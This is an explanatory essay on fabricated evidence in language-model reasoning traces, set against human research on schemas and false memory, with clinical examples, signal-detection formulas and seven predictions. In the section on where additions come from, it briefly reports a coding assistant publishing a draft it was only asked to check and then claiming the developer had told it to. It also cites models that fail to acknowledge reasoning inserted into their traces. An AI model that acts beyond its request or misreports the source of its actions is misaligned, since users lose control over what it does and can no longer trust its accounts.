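# Fabricated evidence in AI reasoning and what research on human schemas and false memory predicts about it

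## What it means for a model's reasoning to fabricate evidence

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Sometimes that reasoning includes a fact about the case that nobody supplied and the model could not have observed. Such an addition is easy to overlook when similar cases usually include the same kind of fact. Psychologists have studied comparable additions in human memory since Frederic Bartlett's work in the 1930s.

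In a hypothetical case, a doctor writes that a patient has had a fever and a cough for three days. Someone gives a model the note and asks what is wrong. The model's reasoning includes the sentence "crackles on auscultation support pneumonia". Auscultation is listening to the body, usually with a stethoscope, and crackles are popping sounds that an infected lung often makes. Pneumonia may well be the right diagnosis, but nothing in the note indicates that anyone listened to the patient's chest.

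The *input* is everything the model receives for the task, including the prompt and any documents, images and tool results. Here it is the note and the question. The *reasoning trace* is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. A *schema* is organised knowledge of what a kind of situation usually contains. Fever, cough and crackles tend to appear together in descriptions of pneumonia, so crackles are schema-consistent in this case whether or not the patient has them. *Fabricated evidence* is a statement in a reasoning trace that the model presents as given or observed, although the input neither contains nor entails it.

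Fabrication covers only what the model "presents as given or observed". If the model had written that pneumonia often causes crackles, it would not have fabricated evidence, because it would have been drawing on its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training and stores in its weights. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, makes the same distinction in its grading instructions. Invented symptoms, measurements and treatment history count as hallucinations, the field's usual word for unsupported output. General clinical knowledge and conditional advice, such as "consider referral if...", do not.

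Real traces contain the same kind of error. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, in which they had to request test results before committing to a diagnosis. One patient's acute myeloid leukaemia had returned after a transplant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had good evidence of the relapse but no result for the gene FLT3. It still treated an FLT3 mutation as "confirmed" and recommended gilteritinib, a drug that targets it. The patient's mutation was in a different gene, TP53, and the model never requested the panel that would have revealed this. Google releases only summaries of Gemini's traces, written by a smaller model, so the word "confirmed" could have come from the summariser. The summariser is unlikely to have invented the mutation itself, because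 Gemini recommended a drug that targets it. Such fabrications were rare in the study.

### Where inference ends

In the strict sense, an input entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the input is true. Much good clinical reasoning reaches conclusions that the input does not entail. For example, a doctor who writes "likely pneumonia" for a patient with fever and cough has not invented anything, even though those symptoms do not entail pneumonia.

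The measured rate of hallucination can depend heavily on how the term is defined. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study from the company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had one model write clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model grade the notes. When the grader had to reject every claim that nobody had explicitly stated, it marked 35.2% of claims as hallucinated on average. When it could accept reasonable medical inference, the figure fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The more lenient grader could also look up medical terms in a reference database, so the change of definition may not explain the whole drop.

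The revised rule accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids, which seems right. It also accepts "in no acute distress" when the vital signs are normal, which is harder to defend. A reader can check a diagnosis against the symptoms, but an observation counts as evidence only because somebody made it, and normal vital signs don't show that anybody looked at the patient. The crackles fail even this lenient rule, because it requires the grader to reject any procedure or test that the conversation does not mention.

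Applying the boundary takes judgment. For *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label 334 steps from 48 traces. Their agreement on which steps contained an unsupported premise was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the two still disagreed on a fair number of steps.

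### True in the world, absent from the source

Suppose the doctor examines the patient an hour later and does hear crackles. The model's sentence turns out to be true, but it is still fabricated evidence because the model had no basis for it when it wrote it. Whether a statement is true is separate from whether it appears in the source, and a source can also contain false statements.

Researchers on text generation have long had trouble distinguishing consistency with a source from agreement with world knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls the first *faithfulness* and the second *factuality*, and notes that some earlier work removed the distinction by treating the source as the standard of fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, separates output that contradicts the source from output that adds information that cannot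 be verified from the source, and notes that these additions are often accurate.

A model can also be unfaithful to a source by correcting its errors. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to summarise a student's work in which Confucius is a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model that summarises the student as having written about a Chinese philosopher misreports the work by removing a mistake that a teacher would need to see when marking it.

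Some grading schemes still count fabricated evidence and incorrect medical knowledge as the same error. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gives a response the same hallucination mark for citing a diagnosis absent from the input as for getting a contraindication wrong. One mark may be enough for a hospital that only wants to know whether to trust the response, but it doesn't show why the error occurred, since a model can have the medical facts right and still cite lung crackles that aren't in the patient's note.

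A model can also fabricate evidence in its reasoning and still give the correct final answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning traces from chemistry models against the molecules under discussion. In one example, the model invents nitrogen atoms in its reasoning and then produces the right molecule, which contains no nitrogen. The paper's test counts a claimed chemical group as fabricated only if it is missing from the input, from the model's own answer and, where the task has one, from the reference answer. This cautious test misses any group that the model made up and then carried into a wrong answer, but the groups it does catch are hard to explain as legitimate steps towards the solution.

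### Neighbouring problems

Four other faults often travel under the same name, and each needs a different check.

A *false claim about the world*, such as "antibiotics cure every kind of pneumonia", concerns medicine in general. A reader can refute it with a textbook alone, without checking the patient's note.

An *invalid inference* draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from real premises, such as deciding that a patient must have pneumonia because they have a fever and a cough. Fabricated evidence can instead involve sound logic applied to an invented premise. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave models a list of connections between points and asked whether the points could be coloured with a few colours so that no two connected points shared one. Models sometimes reasoned from connections that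 were not on the list. When the problem was worded mathematically, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 solvable problems impossible. In 33 of those cases, its answer would have been correct if the invented connections had existed, so teaching such a model better logic would not help much.

An *unreported influence* is an omission. If the prompt mentions that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, and the model adopts that view without acknowledging the colleague, every sentence in its trace may be accurate even though the trace leaves out what drove the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested something close to this by inserting text into models' traces, which changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. Yu and colleagues stress that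 a trace is generated text and need not be a transcript of the computation behind the answer. A sentence in the trace can therefore be fabricated even if it had no effect on the answer, and a doctor who reads it may act on it.

The last neighbouring concept is the *openly marked assumption*. In one case that Braitsch and colleagues report, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had not obtained the laboratory and biopsy results, and wrote that it would work from "what would likely be found". The study classifies this as low-severity hallucinated information. Under the narrower definition, it is a labelled guess, which a reader can discount.

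However, a model can label something as an assumption and later treat it as fact. In another case, Qwen3 Next 80B was unsure what the patient had been taking and wrote that it would assume the cancer drug lenalidomide. A few lines later, its treatment plan included stopping lenalidomide, without adding "if the patient is taking it." Anyone who read only the plan would conclude that the patient was on the drug.

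### Where additions come from

A schema may have produced the crackles. The model was trained on many descriptions of pneumonia, and crackles are common in them, so it may have filled the gap with what it had learned to expect. At least two other processes could produce the same sentence.

One is confusion between the prompt and the model's own earlier text. Early in a long trace, a model might write that crackles would be expected, then later treat that remark as part of the note. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell the two apart. Six open models completed a task with word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word, then judged who had supplied it. With a delay before the test and no feedback, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but credited most of their own to the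 user, correctly attributing only 38%.

Users of the programming assistant Claude Code have reported something similar in everyday work. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* describes a developer asking for a list of typos in a draft. The assistant found five, told itself that they were intentional and that it should publish, published the draft, and then insisted that the instruction had come from the developer. Young describes the assistant writing messages under the user's label while it monitored training runs, and then acting on them. These are anecdotes that can be explained without a schema, and the fault may lie partly in the software around the model.

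The other route to fabrication is pressure to produce an answer. Shortly before Gemini's invented mutation appears, the summary of its trace describes the model considering whether to ask for molecular results, deciding that the final round does not allow it, and concluding "I must solve". Training may add to this pressure if it rewards a plausible answer more than an admission of ignorance. Yu and colleagues find support for this idea across several studies, but the decisive experiment, which would vary only the reward during training, has not been done.

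The FLT3 case shows how hard it is to tell these routes apart afterwards. FLT3 mutations are common in this leukaemia, so a schema would supply one. The model also faced a demand for a definitive diagnosis. The summary refers to earlier treatment with an FLT3 inhibitor, and if the patient's records contained that, the mutation was a fair guess that the model reported as a test result.

Some inventions have a pattern that no obvious schema explains. Heyman and Zylberberg generated their graphs at random, without favouring any point, yet the models most often invented connections between the highest-numbered points, typically 6 and 7. When the same problems concerned friendships between people named in alphabetical order, the most common invention was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names. Even if textbook graphs often join consecutive numbers, that habit should favour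 0 and 1 just as much. So the claim that a schema caused an addition needs evidence that the model adds typical details more often than atypical ones that the input leaves equally open.

Even when the note does mention crackles, a model that reports them may have merely expected them rather than read them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point about models that answer from retrieved documents: if reading and recall would produce the same text, no one can tell from the text which the model did.

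### Measuring recognition

Psychologists have a standard test for separating real memory from a readiness to say yes. They show people some items, then test them on a mixture of those items and *lures*, which fit what was shown but were not part of it. A test on a set of patient notes could use 100 facts from the notes and 100 lures such as the crackles.

- The *hit rate* is the share of shown items that the person or model judges to have been shown: 80 of the 100 real facts gives 80%.
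- The *false alarm rate* is the share of lures that get the same verdict: 30 of the 100 lures gives 30%.
- *Sensitivity*, or d-prime, measures how well the two kinds of item are told apart, and for these rates it is about 1.4, where 0 would be chance.
- *Response bias*, or the criterion *c*, measures the leaning towards one verdict, and here it is about −0.16, a slight leaning towards "shown".

The formulas, which the memory study *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* also uses, are

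d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, and researchers adjust them slightly before calculating.

Two numbers are necessary because a change in bias can look like a change in memory. Suppose a second model accepts 90 of the real facts and 46 of the lures. It has more hits and many more false alarms than the first model, but its d-prime is still about 1.4. Only its criterion has changed, to about −0.6. The second model distinguishes real facts from lures no better than the first, but it accepts both more readily.

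Ranjan and colleagues found that models correctly recognised 76% of the words the user had supplied, but also attributed 62% of their own words to the user. Those two averages give a d-prime of only about 0.4 and show a clear bias towards answering "the user supplied it". Averaging across models can also hide differences between them. When the researchers calculated d-prime separately for each run, most models came out near 0 without feedback, while Llama 3.3 70B reached about 2.0 in the shorter version of the test.

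Ordinary reasoning traces have no fixed list of lures from which to calculate a false alarm rate. A doctor's note, for example, leaves out an unlimited number of things that a model could fabricate. Researchers who audit traces instead use measures such as the share of traces with at least one fabricated statement or the share of all checkable claims that are fabricated. The first can rise just because traces get longer, and neither is directly comparable with a false alarm rate from a memory experiment.

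That gap affects how much research on people can help, and three questions need separate answers. The first is which mechanisms behind human false memories have a real parallel in models, since a person recalling a story no longer has the text, while a model can usually still access its whole input as it writes. The second is which methods for detecting false memories in people also work on a reasoning trace. The third is why *graders*, the people or models who judge whether a piece of reasoning is acceptable, pass fabricated evidence. A human grader may pass the crackles because they fit pneumonia. A model grader may pass them too, but not necessarily for the same reason.

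## How theories of human memory explain added details, and what they predict for models

People often add details to what they remember without meaning to, and psychologists disagree about how this happens. Because a model can usually reread its input, a theory of human memory applies to models only if its mechanism can also work while that input is still available.

### Bartlett and reconstruction from schemas

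Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, had people read unfamiliar material, such as a Native American story called *The War of the Ghosts*, and reproduce it later. Many of their changes brought the material closer to what they already knew. In *Remembering* (1932), he argued that people rebuild a past event from schemas instead of retrieving a copy of it.

Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, find two versions of schema theory in Bartlett's book. In the pure version, a visit to an unfamiliar office slightly changes the visitor's general knowledge of offices and leaves no separate record of that office. To recall the visit, the visitor infers from the schema what must have been there. This explains why people remember books that weren't in the office, but not how anyone could remember that the typewriter was an Underwood. To explain his results, Bartlett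 used a partial version, in which people keep a few specific details and build the rest around them. Almost all later schema theorists have done the same.

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's evidence doesn't show that memory is inherently unreliable, although textbooks often credit him with showing this and he sometimes claimed it himself. One of his participants could still recall two proper names from a story some ten years later. On Ost and Costall's reading, schemas preserve material that fits them and transform material that doesn't. A schema that usually gives the right answer can therefore also cause errors.

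Wagoner points out in *The Constructive Mind* that the modern idea of a schema, as a stored knowledge structure, is one Bartlett was trying to overcome. It owes more to Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher who in 1975 described knowledge of a situation as a frame with slots. Information from the environment fills the slots, and default values fill any that remain empty. Brewer and Nakamura give the example of someone who claims to have seen a room's ceiling, although eye-movement recordings show that they never looked up. In these terms, the doctor's note leaves the slot for chest sounds empty, and "crackles" is the obvious default for pneumonia.

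A person can add a default when they first take in an event or when they later recall it. Brewer and Nakamura suggest that schemas may also affect memory without adding anything, by directing attention, helping to preserve new details, guiding the search for a memory, or influencing what a person chooses to report. Correctly recalling typical details is therefore weak evidence that someone is filling slots, and recalling a typical detail that wasn't there is clearer evidence.

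### Gist traces and activated words

Much of the later research uses a word-list task known as DRM, after the psychologists Deese, Roediger and McDermott. People study related words such as "butter", "knife" and "slice", and many later remember "bread", which was not on the list. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews three explanations of this error.

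According to *fuzzy-trace theory*, people store two traces of an event in parallel: a verbatim trace of its exact details and a gist trace of its meaning. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of a bank robbery, where the colour of the robber's jacket would belong to the verbatim trace and the fact of the robbery to the gist trace. "Bread" wasn't on the word list but matches its gist, so people are inclined to accept it. Someone with a good verbatim trace can reject it because they clearly remember the words that were on the list. Verbatim traces usually fade faster than gist traces, so over time people become less able to reject such words but are still inclined to accept them.

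The *activation-monitoring* account explains false memories in two steps. First, reading "butter" automatically makes "bread" a little easier to think of, and "knife" and "slice" add to the effect, so by the end of the list "bread" comes to mind readily even though it isn't on the list. The person then has to decide whether they read the word or only thought of it, and a false memory results when that check fails. The best predictor of false recall is how strongly the list words bring the missing word to mind, which supports the first step. Evidence for the second step is that warnings about the illusion reduce it, though they don't remove it.

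In *global matching* models, each studied word leaves a trace made of features. At the test, the system compares the new word with every trace and adds up the matches, so "bread" can score highly by sharing a few features with each of many words. This process needs neither a gist nor an existing association, so it explains false memories for made-up words and abstract images well, even though they have no established meaning.

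### Inferring where a memory came from

The monitoring step comes from a broader theory, the *source monitoring framework*, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed. It holds that memories are not labeled with their origin, so people infer it from a memory's qualities, including its sensory detail, its sense of time and place, and any record of the thinking that went into it. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. Imagined events usually leave less sensory detail and more record of mental effort than perceived ones, so a vivid thought that came easily is hard to tell from an observation.

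People also rely on plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone deciding that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the paper's politics. The accuracy of such guesses depends on how well the world matches the person's expectations. According to the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, most everyday checks are quick, but people tend to check more systematically when a mistake would have serious consequences. For instance, they might remember that Frank was out of town on the night they seem to recall seeing him at a party.

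A reasoning trace has no source labels either, so the model would have to check the earlier text to tell whether "crackles on auscultation" came from the doctor's note, its weights or an earlier guess.

### Where the theories disagree

Similarity is central to all these accounts, but they differ on which kind matters. Early experiments found more false memories after lists of associated words than after lists from a single category, which seemed to support the activation account. But the associated words also brought the missing word to mind more strongly. When one group of researchers matched the lists on that strength, the difference disappeared, although their associative lists still contained some words from the same category. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of the theories readily explains all the results.

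The theories also disagree about what survives in memory. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory partly to counter the claim that people lose the exact details and keep only the gist, according to *The distinctions of false and fuzzy memories*. Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher had already argued in 1983 that memory for complex events is much richer than a pure schema theory allows.

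These theories suggest different patterns to look for in a model's traces. If association is responsible, a model should add details that often appear near the words in its input, even when they fit the case as a whole poorly. If gist is responsible, the added details should fit the overall interpretation, whatever words the note uses. With a source monitoring error, a detail would often appear in the trace first as a possibility and later as a fact. The model that assumed its patient was taking lenalidomide, and then planned to stop the drug, fits this pattern well.

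### When filling a gap is a good guess

Adding a typical detail can be rational, because a person who fills in a detail that is usually present will usually be right. *Optimal forgetting* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2020) starts from a Bayesian view of memory, in which prior knowledge corrects errors and fills in missing details.

The accuracy of the guess depends on why the detail is missing. Suppose 90% of patients with some condition have a certain sign, and doctors mention it in half of the cases where it is present but never record its absence. Out of 1,000 notes, 900 concern patients with the sign, and 450 of those don't mention it. The other 100 don't mention it because the patient doesn't have it. The patient therefore has the sign in 450 of the 550 notes that don't mention it, or 82%.

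If doctors mention the sign in 95% of the cases where it is present, silence becomes much more informative:

| How often doctors mention the sign when present | Silent notes, sign present | Silent notes, sign absent | Chance of the sign, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

In symbols, if *p* is the share of patients with the sign and *m* is the chance that a doctor mentions it when present,

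P(present | silent) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

The result also depends on how often doctors record that the sign is absent. If they wrote "sign absent" in half of the cases without it, only 50 of those cases would have notes that don't mention the sign. When a note didn't mention the sign, the chance that the patient had it would then be 450 out of 500, the original 90%. The omission would carry no information, because it would be equally common with and without the sign.

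The last row of the table describes an exhaustive input, such as a graph puzzle that lists every connection, so adding an unlisted connection is an error. Clinical notes are rarely exhaustive, so it may be reasonable for a model to infer a sign they don't mention. Even then, 82% justifies writing "the patient probably has this sign", but not "the examination found this sign".

Nagy and colleagues go further and treat memory as compression. A memory with limited capacity has to trade the amount of information it stores, called the rate *R*, against the expected error in what it later reconstructs, called the distortion *D*. The best trade-off minimises

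D + βR

where a larger β means stronger compression. Knowledge of how the world usually works improves the bargain, because the memory can store what sets an event apart and regenerate the rest. The benefit depends on the event being of a familiar kind. A chess player's experience should help them remember a position from a real game far more than a board on which someone has shuffled the pieces.

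On this view, typical errors result from a trade-off that makes good use of limited storage. This trade-off is less necessary for a model that can reread its input.

### An exact store and a network that fills in

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer simulation of how schemas might form in the brain and then distort memories. An *autoassociative network*, representing the hippocampus, stores an event after one exposure and can retrieve the whole pattern from a fragment. A *generative network*, representing areas of the cortex, learns more slowly to compress events into a few underlying variables and to rebuild the events from those variables.

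The exact store trains the generative network. In the main simulations, the store first memorised 10,000 pictures of simple scenes. Spens and Burgess then fed it random noise, which made it reproduce stored pictures, much as the hippocampus is thought to replay memories during rest. The generative network learned from these replays until it could rebuild a whole scene from part of it. Through this training it acquired schemas, which are expectations about what such scenes contain.

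Rebuilding an event in this way makes it more typical. When the network reconstructed different handwritten examples of the same digit, the reconstructions were more alike than the originals.

In an extended version of the model, schemas influence memories from the start. The generative network predicts each part of a new scene, and the store keeps exact details where the prediction is poor and a compact description of the rest. At recall, the network generates a typical scene from the description, and the stored details replace the parts that differ. If the prediction error required to store a detail is raised, the store keeps fewer exact details and recalled scenes become more typical.

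The label attached to a scene also affects how it is recalled. Spens and Burgess stored the same blurred shape once with the concept "cube" and once with "sphere", and the recalled shape moved towards its label both times. They also simulated the word-list task with a network trained on the words of simple stories. The network often recalled the related word missing from the list, and did so more often after longer lists, as people do.

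These simulations show that an exact store and a schema-learning network are enough to produce such errors, but not that the brain works this way. The scenes were simple and static, and Spens and Burgess did not simulate forgetting or limited capacity in the exact store.

Later work draws a closer comparison with language models. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* extends the approach to sequences of experiences, which the hippocampus encodes in compressed form. In a talk summary published by the University of Oxford, Spens describes the hippocampus as retrieving relevant episodes into working memory, where the cortical network uses them to generate its output. The paper compares this process to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to a language model's input. *GENESIS* (2025), which has a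 similar design with limited capacity in both of its systems, also reproduces gist-based distortions.

A model's weights are a fairly good match for the generative network. Both learn regularities from many examples, and both can produce a typical case from a partial cue. The model's *context window*, the text that it can process at one time, is a less certain match for the exact store.

The first match fails because the model's input stays available. In the extended simulation, recall relies on schemas because the store never kept the predictable details, but the doctor's note is still there word for word when the model writes about crackles. Ordinary forgetting can't explain the addition unless the note has dropped out of the context window or the surrounding software has replaced it with a summary. Otherwise, either the model didn't use the note on that point or its learned expectations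 outweighed the note's text.

Another difference is that the brain's exact store trains the generative network, while a model's input normally leaves its weights unchanged. In the simulation, exact details automatically overwrite the schema's prediction, but details in a prompt don't automatically override a model's prediction. The context window also holds the model's own reasoning so far, so once the model has written that the patient has crackles, the window contains that invented finding word for word, alongside the note.

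### Why a good fit cannot rule out a lure

Suppose a memory system decides whether it has encountered an item by measuring how well the item fits. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some lures, which are items the system never studied, any threshold strict enough to exclude the lure will also reject at least one studied item.

The system represents each item *x* as a list of numbers, or vector, φ(x), so that items with similar meanings lie close together. A question about memory corresponds to another vector, *w*. The score of an item is the inner product of the two, which is the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair:

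f(x) = w · φ(x)

The system accepts an item if its score reaches a threshold τ. Now take studied items x₁ to xₖ and a lure *c* that lies close to a weighted average of them:

φ(c) = Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ) + ε

The weights aᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The vector ε is the gap between the lure and the average, and its length is at most δ. The theorem states that if every studied item passes the threshold by at least a margin *m*, so that f(xᵢ) ≥ τ + m, then

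f(c) ≥ τ + m − δ

So if δ is smaller than *m*, the system accepts the lure. If the lure lies exactly on the average, δ is 0 and no threshold can accept all the studied items while rejecting the lure.

The proof takes one line:

f(c) = Σ aᵢf(xᵢ) + w · ε ≥ (τ + m) − ‖w‖‖ε‖ ≥ τ + m − δ

The first step holds because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. That average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, which is at least τ + m. The gap can reduce the total by at most the length of *w* times the length of ε. The last step requires *w* to have a length of at most 1, a condition missing from the paper.

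For example, suppose "butter", "knife" and "slice" score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If "bread" lies midway between them, it scores 0.8. A threshold that admits "butter" must be 0.7 or lower, so it also admits "bread". Moving "bread" 0.05 away from the midpoint could lower its score to 0.75 at worst, which would still pass.

The theorem mainly assumes that the system judges by a score of this kind and that the lure lies close enough to an average of the studied items. A lure can be related to those items in meaning without being close enough. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures from the standard word lists were close enough, yet one of their systems accepted only 58% of them at the threshold they used. For the rejected lures, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed at that threshold, perhaps because the threshold also excluded some of the studied words.

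The theorem is also about recognition, meaning whether a system accepts "bread" when someone asks about it. It doesn't explain why a model would bring up crackles. Barman and colleagues declare financial interests in a company, Dynamis Labs, so their broader claims about commercial memory systems call for some care, but anyone can check the proof.

Systems with a separate verifier or an exact record of what they received are exempt. Barman and colleagues count a language model's context window as such a record because the model can compare a word with the literal text. The language models they tested rejected the word-list lures. People have no such record. Barman and colleagues argue that when people try to work out where a memory came from, they use the same overlapping representations that caused the confusion.

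A model can have a record and still fail to find the right line in it. In the same paper, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B retrieved facts from its context almost perfectly when there were fewer than 100 similar facts, and almost never when there were more than 200, though these limits come from one model on one test. The exemption also only helps a model that checks the text. If the model instead judges the crackles by how well they fit the case, the theorem applies again.

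### Seven predictions

Together, the theories lead to seven predictions about fabricated evidence in reasoning traces. Some of these would also follow from other explanations, such as pressure to produce an answer, so confirming them would be weaker evidence for a memory-like mechanism.

1. Additions are typical of the situation. Schema, gist and association all predict more typical additions than unusual ones where the input leaves both equally open.

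2. Additions increase where the input is silent. Defaults fill empty slots, so stating a detail in the note should leave less room for an invented one. The Bayesian account also predicts fewer additions when the model knows that the input is exhaustive. If a model invents as much in a fully specified puzzle as in a brief clinical note, it isn't making sensible estimates of what the writer left out.

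3. Additions support a conclusion that the model already favours. The blurred shape became more like a cube or a sphere depending on its label. Similarly, suggesting a different diagnosis while keeping the rest of the note the same should change which findings the model invents. Pressure to justify an answer would have much the same effect, so this result alone couldn't separate the two explanations.

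4. Additions are confident and recur across samples. People are often highly confident that they saw the missing word. A model's weights don't change between runs, so if it receives the same note ten times, the same crackles should keep appearing, whereas a random slip would vary. Agreement between samples would then be poor evidence that a detail came from the note.

5. Asking for the source reduces additions. The question should prompt the kind of systematic check that people often skip. The effect may be limited, because a model can infer a plausible source just as the newspaper reader did. Asking it to quote the relevant line should work better than asking whether it is sure.

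6. Consulting an exact record prevents additions. In fuzzy-trace theory, verbatim memory lets people reject a lure that matches the gist, and the lure theorem exempts systems that can check an exact record. The prediction applies to a real search of the note for crackles or an equivalent finding. If the model carries out that search correctly and still reports them as observed, these theories don't explain the error.

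7. Graders with the same schema miss additions. A grader who expects crackles in pneumonia has little reason to stop at the sentence. Being stricter may not help a grader who judges by fit, because a standard high enough to exclude the crackles could also exclude findings that really are in the note. Such a grader should miss typical additions more often than odd ones, and knowing more medicine could make this worse unless the grader goes back to the note.

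## Experiments on people who remember what was never shown

Psychologists have tested several of these predictions on people. In most of the experiments, people see or read something familiar that is missing a typical part and then say what was there.

### Offices, scripts and word lists

In *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981), William Brewer and James Treyens had students wait for about 35 seconds in a room furnished as a graduate student's office. They took the students elsewhere and unexpectedly asked what had been in the room. Of the 30 students who wrote down everything they could recall, 29 listed a desk and a chair, but only 8 listed a skull that was also there. Nine listed books, although the office had none.

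That error rate is partly a result of which objects the experimenters left out of the room. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that false memory studies typically withhold the item people most expect, which can make prior knowledge look mostly harmful. The study is therefore good evidence that people add typical objects to their memories, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this causes errors in everyday life.

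Bower, Black and Turner (1979) used written stories, which are closer to a doctor's note. In one, John feels bad, checks in with a receptionist and looks through some magazines. A nurse asks him to take off his clothes, and the doctor prescribes some pills. The story omits most of the 20 or so actions that make up a visit to the doctor, including John's arrival at the office and the nurse checking his blood pressure.

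Eighteen students read 18 of these stories, spent 20 minutes on another task and then wrote down what they remembered of each. When they had read only one story about a routine, 19% of the actions they recalled were typical of the routine but missing from the story. When they had also read a parallel story, such as Bill's visit to the dentist, 31% were. The instructions may have encouraged some of these additions, because they allowed students to give the gist of an event if they couldn't remember the wording.

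A recognition test on 45 other students avoided that problem. They rated each statement from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). The false statements were plausible and typically paired an action with the wrong person or place.

| Stories read about the same routine | Actions in the story | Typical actions left out | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
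| 2 | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The students accepted typical actions far more readily than false ones, which fits the first prediction. But after a single story, their average rating for the missing actions was 3.91, just below the midpoint of the scale, so the average student was undecided about having read them. The average leaned towards having read them only after two or three stories.

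Some of that increase came from mix-ups, such as confusing Bill's arrival at the dentist's with John's at the doctor's. But ratings also rose, from 3.49 to 4.75, for actions that none of the stories mentioned. They rose even when the parallel action was a different one that played the same role in the routine, from 2.73 to 4.73. For example, reading that a hygienist had X-rayed Bill's teeth could make students more willing to accept that a nurse had checked John's blood pressure. Bower and colleagues caution that they had not balanced the materials for these last comparisons.

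This interference between stories helped Bower and colleagues choose between two explanations of the error. In the first, readers store a separate, completed copy of the script for each story, and might forget which lines they read and which they filled in. That would not explain why reading the dentist story affects memory of the doctor story. The researchers preferred the second explanation, in which readers store only the stated actions for each story, while all the stories activate the same general script.

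In a pilot study, the researchers unexpectedly found that readers were less likely to accept a missing action as having been in the story when the story stated two other actions from the same part of the routine than when it stated one. This fits the second prediction, that a fuller input leads to less invention, though it is only a pilot result.

Word lists produce higher error rates. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of words, each made up of words related to one missing word. The students recalled the missing word for 40% of the lists in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used longer lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had actually heard. According to Coane and colleagues, four or five related words can be enough to produce the illusion, and it recurs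 when the same people are retested.

Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, studied why some people make this error more often than others. They gave 202 young adults five word lists, four tests of memory for specific details and four tests of generalisation, such as inferring that two objects belong together because each had appeared with a third. People with better memory for details falsely recalled fewer of the missing words. Once the analysis accounted for this, people who generalised well were no more prone to the error than anyone else. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that poor memory for details matters more than a strong tendency to generalise, which is a popular explanation for false memory.

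### Evidence that fits a diagnosis or a verdict

Fabricated evidence often helps to defend a conclusion, whereas remembering "bread" does not. The closest human studies are therefore those in which people reach a judgement and then remember the evidence for it.

Hal Arkes and Allan Harkness's *Effect of Making a Diagnosis on Subsequent Recognition of Symptoms* (1980) reports experiments very close to the case of the invented crackles. They showed people lists of symptoms, which in one experiment pointed to Down's syndrome, and later tested which symptoms they recognised. Diagnosing the condition made people more likely to claim they had seen other symptoms of it that were not on the list, and this could happen even when the diagnosis was correct.

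A diagnosis can also change what clinicians report when memory is not the main difficulty. In *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, clinicians described features of a patient's appearance. Suggesting a diagnosis substantially changed which features they reported, while changing how much they focused on that diagnosis had only a small effect. A later suggestion of a competing diagnosis did not lead them to reinterpret what they saw. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can help a clinician notice a real feature. The result is still relevant to models because it suggests that an expectation can influence a description without any forgetting.

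Jurors have to piece together a story from witnesses who each tell only part of it, often out of order. In a study published in full in 1988, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave people evidence from the real murder trial of a man called Johnson, who had killed a man called Caldwell. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes the material as 119 short statements, such as "Johnson laughed at Caldwell". Some statements belonged to the prosecution's story of murder, some to the defence's story of self-defence, and others to both or neither.

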